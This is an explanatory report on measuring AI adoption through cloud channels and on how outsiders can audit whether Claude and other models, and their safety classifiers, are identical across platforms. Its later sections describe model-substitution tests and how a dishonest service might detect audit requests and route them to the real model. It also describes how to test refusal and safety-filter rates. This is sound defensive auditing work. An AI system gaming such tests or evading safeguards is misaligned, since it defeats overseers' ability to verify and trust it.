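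Total use and use per person can give very different impressions of access. India had 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use in November 2025, more than any country except the United States (Anthropic). But it ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, The Indian Express reported. Four states with much of the country's software industry accounted for more than half of India's use.

The index also can't show whether use is growing, because it measures each country against the others. Suppose the world has only two countries, A and B, with equal populations. A has 60 conversations and B has 40, so their scores are 1.2 and 0.8. A year later, A has 180 and B has 80. Use in B has doubled, but its score has fallen to 0.62.

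For the same reason, the gap between countries can widen without poorer ones using Claude less. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries that use Claude most per person accounted for 48 per cent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 per cent. If use per person were equal in about 120 countries, any 20 of them would account for roughly 17 per cent. Within the United States, the gap between states was shrinking.

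Microsoft uses a broader measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. Worldwide, that share rose from 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8 per cent in the second. It was 28.8 per cent in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2 per cent in the "Global South", and the gap had widened, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 per cent. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st at 33.0 per cent, just ahead of Germany at 32.3 per cent (Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*).

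These figures are estimates that Microsoft makes by adjusting data from its own products for other operating systems, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) acknowledges that the metric is imperfect. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft substitutes a regional average where a country has too little data, and that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

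Estimates of AI use can differ even within one country, depending on what is measured. Microsoft put AI use in Ireland at 49.9 per cent of working-age people, while its separate Work Trend Index found that 63 per cent of Irish workers used AI tools at work (Goron, in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*). These figures can both be correct because the second leaves out people without jobs.

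### Cloud traffic is missing

Neither measure is much use for judging cloud distribution. THD reports that the June country figures for Claude cover chat and Cowork. Anthropic analyses its API traffic separately, but only the traffic "routed directly through Anthropic", according to its June report (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land says that this channel is distinct from Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Claude Platform on AWS might count as direct traffic, because Anthropic runs the model there.

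The country index leaves out all use on Bedrock and Google's own service. This is a large omission, because cloud platforms brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

It could even reverse a ranking. In the example above, A had 60 conversations and B had 40 in the first year. Suppose businesses also sent 20 requests through cloud platforms in A and 80 in B, and each request counts as one conversation. The totals are then 80 and 120, so A's score falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and B's rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

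Microsoft's measure probably misses most of this traffic too. It is based on people's use of AI websites and apps on more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). When a nurse presses the summary button in the hospital software, the request to Claude goes from the software firm's server to Bedrock, so the nurse's computer shows only the hospital software. Cloud distribution could therefore bring AI to thousands of hospitals without changing either measure.

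### Asking firms and users

A survey of firms can count AI that they use through a cloud. The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and publishes the results by firm size. Its basic question is whether a firm uses AI, so the answer doesn't show which developer or cloud supplied the AI. A firm might also answer no because it doesn't know that a product it bought contains a model.

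Firm size strongly affects how such results should be read. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 each. If 20 per cent of the small firms and 60 per cent of the large ones use AI, then 24 per cent of all firms use it, and those firms employ 57 per cent of all workers. A claim about small businesses needs the 20 per cent figure, which can't be worked out from either of those averages alone.

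Evidence of benefit is weaker still. In Anthropic's first Economic Index survey, 86 per cent of respondents said that AI made them faster, 82 per cent that it widened the scope of their work, and 69 per cent that it improved its quality. Only 27 per cent reported savings on services they would otherwise have bought. The sample was about 9,700 Claude users, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the study period, so people who tried Claude and gave up were unlikely to be counted. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers.

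Equal access may also bring unequal benefits. Anthropic reported in March that conversations succeeded about 4 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, after adjusting for task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, in which case newer users start at a disadvantage. But people who got poor results may also have left before six months. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

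### Did OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock increase use?

The comparison of AWS's and Google's customers suggested earlier is a *difference-in-differences* test. It takes the growth in use among customers whose access changed and subtracts the growth in a similar group whose access didn't. Azure customers, who already had OpenAI's models, could also serve as the second group. In this invented example, a researcher surveys both groups before and after the change and asks whether each firm uses any frontier model.

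| Firms based on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Azure | 45% | 50% | +5 points |

effect = (52 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 7 percentage points

OpenAI's arrival accounts for 7 of the 12 points only if the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Use may already have been growing faster among AWS customers than among Azure customers. Before OpenAI's general release, Amazon said that customers' spending on Bedrock had risen 170 per cent from one quarter to the next. The researcher can check for this by repeating the calculation for an earlier period. If use had risen by 9 points among AWS firms and 4 points among Azure firms in the previous six months, AWS firms were already gaining 5 points more. OpenAI's arrival would then account for about 2 of the 7 points.

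Claude was already on Bedrock, so growth in the use of OpenAI's models there could come partly from firms that already used a frontier model. Suppose the share of AWS firms using OpenAI's models rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while the share using any frontier model rises from 40 to 52 per cent. OpenAI could report the 20-point rise as a great success, but if no firm stopped using frontier models, at least 8 of those points would have come from firms that already used another one.

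Other releases make the result harder to interpret. Fable 5 launched, was withdrawn and returned in June and July, and GPT-5.6 arrived in the same months. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. A release that affects both groups equally cancels out of the comparison, but Bedrock's new data-sharing rule for Fable affected only AWS customers. If Claude's general release in Microsoft Foundry fell within the test period, it would have increased use among Azure firms and hidden part of OpenAI's effect. Some AWS firms also bought from OpenAI directly, before and after June.

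The sample must be large as well. If the researcher surveys 400 different firms in each group each time, the standard error is:

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 400] = 0.05, or 5 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the survey can't show that the effect was positive. With 4,000 firms in each group, the interval narrows to between 4 and 10 points.

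A comparison within AWS would avoid some of these problems. The first models ran only in US regions, so AWS customers that had to keep their data in Europe couldn't use them. These customers make a better comparison group than Azure's because they used the same cloud company as the American firms and otherwise had much the same catalogue. They still face different laws and come from a different mix of industries, and the researcher would need to check that both groups' use had been growing at a similar rate before June.

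### "Faster than any other provider"

On 1 December 2026, OpenAI said that in less than six months on Bedrock its models had "grown faster than any other provider". The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence about access because OpenAI did not give the starting level, the unit or the period it used for its rivals.

The starting level matters because a newcomer can grow quickly from almost nothing. Suppose use of OpenAI's models went from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens a day while use of Claude went from 100 billion to 300 billion. OpenAI's use would have grown 20-fold and Claude's threefold, but Claude's daily use would have risen by more than ten times as many tokens.

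Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) reported the claim as growth in use, but OpenAI didn't specify this and could equally have meant revenue or the number of customers. The growth rate can vary greatly depending on the measure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 customers had grown nearly sevenfold, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). The two figures cover different groups of customers, so falling prices may explain only part of the difference.

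The period of "less than 6 months" roughly fits the general release in June and leaves out the preview that began in April. OpenAI may have compared those months with the same months for other developers, or with each developer's own first six months on Bedrock. In the second comparison, a developer that joined when Bedrock was small would probably look slow. Bedrock as a whole grew 17-fold in a year, which at a steady rate is about fourfold in six months (√17 ≈ 4.1), so a developer whose tokens quadrupled would only have kept pace with the service.

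OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing monthly figures for its token usage, revenue and number of active customers on Bedrock, and Amazon could publish the same figures for the other developers. The companies would need to count customers new to frontier models separately, since they are the ones who gained access. From December, the figures should also separate usage paid for with OpenAI's own credits.

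### Concentration among developers and platforms

Broad access is also supposed to make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of every seller's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A market with one seller has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

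AI models sold through the cloud have two sets of sellers, the developers and the platforms. In an invented market with sales of $100 million each year, each developer at first sells through one platform. A year later, developers A and C also sell through platform X.

| Sales, $ million | Platform X | Platform Y | Platform Z | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1:** Developer A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
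| Developer B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Developer C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Platform's total | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| **Year 2:** Developer A | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Developer B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Developer C | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Platform's total | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI for developers | 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800 | 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400 |
| HHI for platforms | 30² + 50² + 20² = 3,800 | 70² + 10² + 20² = 5,400 |

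Developers now compete on more equal terms, but customers depend much more on platform X. A company could truthfully cite the more equal competition as evidence of choice, while a critic could cite the increased dependence as evidence that the platform is a gatekeeper.

Leaving out direct sales can exaggerate the platforms' position. Suppose the three developers between them sell another $100 million directly in year 2, in the same proportions of 40, 30 and 30. Platform X's share of all sales is then 35 per cent. If each developer's direct service counts as a separate channel, the HHI for sales channels is 2,200.

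Public figures aren't detailed enough to calculate either index for the real market. Haranas calls AWS a $169 billion leader in cloud market share, but that figure covers everything AWS sells, including storage and ordinary computing. Amazon said that AWS's AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year in the spring, but even that includes more than sales of models on Bedrock. A company's share of cloud computing is poor evidence of its share of model sales. The reported revenue from Anthropic's filing is closer to the data the indexes need, but it doesn't break down sales by cloud and covers only one developer.

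Jassy's forecast shows why both indices are necessary. According to Millward, he expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95 per cent of work within two to three years. If each came from a different developer and they shared sales equally, the developers' HHI would be between 1,250 and 1,667, below the guidelines' threshold. If customers bought all of them through Bedrock, the platforms' HHI would be 10,000. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has already ordered these companies to provide information about their partnerships, could ask for annual sales by developer and channel and publish both indices without revealing any company's prices.

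## How can an outsider check that a model is the same, and as well guarded, on every platform?

The same model name on three platforms can refer to three slightly different services. Customers can't inspect the weights or the software that runs them, so they have to judge mainly from the model's answers. With enough answers, an outsider can often show that two services differ. Finding out why is harder, and checking how well each company watches for misuse requires other evidence.

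### Why one name can cover different services

A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing one partly at random, so small changes in the calculation can change the text. Chips are one source of such changes. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needed its own optimisations. Another is *quantization*, storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money.

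Platforms can also add components around the model, such as a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the customer may not see) or a filter. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default filters in Microsoft Foundry block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm of medium severity or higher. Bedrock customers must set up Guardrails themselves. Microsoft says its defaults cover all models except audio ones, but a tester should confirm that this includes Claude, which Anthropic operates.

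Features differ even within Foundry. Anthropic says the Azure-hosted version of Claude lacks code execution and supports only basic versions of web search. When a model has two hosting options, customers get this version by default. Two customers could therefore ask the same Claude model the same question and get different answers because one had a better search tool.

The same model can score much better on one host than on another. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on several hosts and got noticeably different scores on one mathematics exam (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). On a set of difficult science questions, Bedrock's version scored 6.3 percentage points below the best host, though scores later improved (Durner, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, blog post). This model has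 public weights, so each host can set it up in its own way. The gaps may be smaller for Claude on Bedrock, where AWS uses Anthropic's software.

### Model equality testing

A benchmark can miss a change that leaves the score the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the whole range of answers that two services give:

1. Send about 25 prompts to both services, roughly ten times each, with the same settings.
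2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which their characters match.
3. Average these counts for pairs from the first service, pairs from the second, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Calculate the distance between the services, a version of a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

   distance = average within first + average within second − 2 × average across

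5. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. The share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large shows how often chance alone would do so.

Suppose the averages are 30 matches within the first service, 32 within the second and 24 between the two. The distance is 30 + 32 − (2 × 24) = 14. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 14 or more, a distance that large would arise by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time, and the tester can conclude that the services differ.

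In simulations with known changes, such as quantization and hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent. It always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but detected switches between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. The weights of these models are public, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. A service failed only if it differed from the original at both of two common levels of precision. Eleven services failed, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Three of the four Bedrock services failed, while all four Azure services passed. Each audit cost $1 or less.

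These results are now out of date, and they don't show that Bedrock's versions were worse. A service can fail because its answers are less varied, and the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. He disclosed this connection, and the researchers published their code so others could check the result.

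The method is harder to apply to Claude or GPT because outsiders can't run the original model themselves. They can compare Bedrock with Anthropic's own service, but if the two differ, they can't tell from the test which one changed. They can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal an unannounced change.

### Honest differences and dishonest sellers

Later research found that equality tests can wrongly flag honest companies. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a platform's system prompt alone can cause a text-based test to indicate falsely that the platform has substituted another model. It proposes comparing the tools a model chooses for a task instead of the text it writes.

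*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for legitimate differences in settings before it checks for odd answers. With 200 requests, it falsely flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a cheaper or older model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Adapted versions of Gao's test and a 2025 successor detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. The company was evaluating its own method. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

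A dishonest seller might also recognise test requests and send them to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Test requests should therefore look like ordinary use.

The clearest signs that a service has substituted another model come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official service's to nearly twice as high. The study excluded documented cloud channels such as Azure, so it is not evidence against them, but it shows that safety results from an unverified service may apply to a different model from the one advertised.

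### The Claude faults of 2025

Official services can also give worse answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Less than 0.0004% |
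| A wrong setting on TPU servers put stray characters into answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not given | Not affected | Not affected |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not given | Not affected | Not affected |

The third fault shows how using another type of chip adds ways to fail. Parts of the calculation on TPUs ran at different levels of precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. When they removed it in August, they exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips.

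Offering the model on several platforms also slowed the repair. Anthropic had a fix for the routing fault on 4 September. It finished installing the fix on its own service and Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. But the worst problems were on Anthropic's own service, so buying directly from the developer did not protect customers.

An outsider could easily have missed the fault on Bedrock. If each request had a 0.18 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, a test of 500 requests would have had a 41 per cent chance of never reaching one (0.9982⁵⁰⁰ = 0.41). The requests also weren't independent, because a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so a tester should spread requests over several accounts and days.

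Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic said it had since built more sensitive evaluations and would run quality checks continuously on live systems.

Testers also need to separate the model from the product around it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, and that the API and the weights were unaffected. Comparing Claude Code with Claude on Bedrock at that time would have wrongly suggested that the model differed.

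### A fair comparison of safeguards

Two services can produce equally good text and still refuse different requests. In June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and Microsoft's document described matching safeguards for Fable 5. In both designs, classifiers check for dangerous dual-use requests, and a blocked request returns a marked refusal. Neither document gives the threshold at which the classifiers block a request.

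To compare the platforms, a tester would first need permission, because AWS's rules prohibit deliberate evasion of safety filters. The developer and the platforms could approve a set of requests and a period of several months without learning which accounts the tester would use or exactly when. The tester would also need enough capacity. In June, Microsoft's default limit for Fable 5 on pay-as-you-go accounts was zero requests a minute, so a tester had to request a higher limit.

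The tester should then send the same requests to every platform in random order during the same hours, with the same model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning effort. Ideally, the tester would do this twice, first with each platform's default filters to show what an ordinary customer gets, and then with the filters matched as closely as possible. The matched test helps to show whether a difference comes from the filters or from the system underneath them. *RefusalBench* (2026) similarly says that its results measure a company's whole route to the model and can't isolate the weights.

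Scoring needs at least two rates, the share of harmful requests that the service wrongly allows and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. A service that refused everything would score perfectly on the first rate but be useless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) shows why both rates are needed. Between two generations of Llama, wrongful refusals on one test rose from 6.62 to 8.61 per cent, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12 per cent.

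The tester should also record where each refusal came from. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals written by the model from those in which the service returns no text. With Fable, Opus 4.8 may instead answer a blocked request. Foundry doesn't support automatic switching on the server, so customers there must build it into their own software. Unless the tester records which model answered, they could mistake an answer from Opus for a failure of Fable's classifiers.

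### How much can 500 requests show?

Suppose a platform wrongly allows 10 of 500 harmful requests, or 2 per cent. The true rate could be higher or lower, because another 500 requests would give a slightly different result. One standard formula for the 95 per cent interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of requests (500) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the 500 requests are independent, so sending 50 requests ten times each would give the tester less information.

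Suppose a second platform allows 20 of 500 requests, or 4 per cent. If the tester had used different requests on each platform, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in failure rates would run from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points. That interval would include zero, so even a doubled failure rate could be due to chance.

Sending the same requests to both platforms makes it easier to compare their strictness. Suppose both platforms allow the same 8 requests, only the first allows another 2, and only the second allows another 12. If the platforms were equally strict, each of these 14 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen about 1.3 per cent of the time, so this result is fairly strong evidence that the second platform is less strict.

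Showing that two platforms are equally strict takes more requests than showing that they differ, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. The tester should decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore. If that is 1 percentage point and both platforms allow exactly 2 per cent of requests in the test, the tester needs about 1,500 separate requests on each platform for the confidence interval for the difference to fit within that limit. The observed rates will rarely match exactly, so the test should be larger.

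### Which controls need an audit?

Test requests can't show who reads flagged prompts, how many employees can access stored text, or how fast a company responds to an attack. These controls also differ between platforms by design. For Claude hosted on Azure, Anthropic reviews flagged content, which stays on Azure, and keeps the classifier scores on its own systems outside Azure. On Bedrock, AWS staff may review Fable traffic. Anyone claiming that the two platforms are equally well guarded therefore has to compare results, such as how quickly each detects the same misuse.

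| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Every platform runs the same model and classifiers | Attestation records from each machine, which an auditor compares across platforms |
| Monitoring is equally good | Controlled misuse from test accounts, with the time to detection on each platform |
| Staff access is equally limited | A sample of access logs, with the reason for each access |
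| Companies respond equally fast | Timed exercises, and the date on which each platform installed every important fix |

Much of this evidence requires the companies to cooperate. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods need access that hosted services don't give. A mathematical proof that a service ran the right model would require less trust, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one answer from a small image model.

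Developers' safety policies are a weak substitute for an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers judged what the policies promised, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Some of the policies have changed since.

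As an easier first step, developers could publish their existing test results by platform. Microsoft refers Foundry customers to Anthropic's *system card* for Mythos 5, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Such a report would be more useful to those customers if it named the platform, software version, filter settings and date for each safeguard test. Developers could then repeat a smaller set of tests on every platform after each major update, and an outside auditor could check a random sample of the results.
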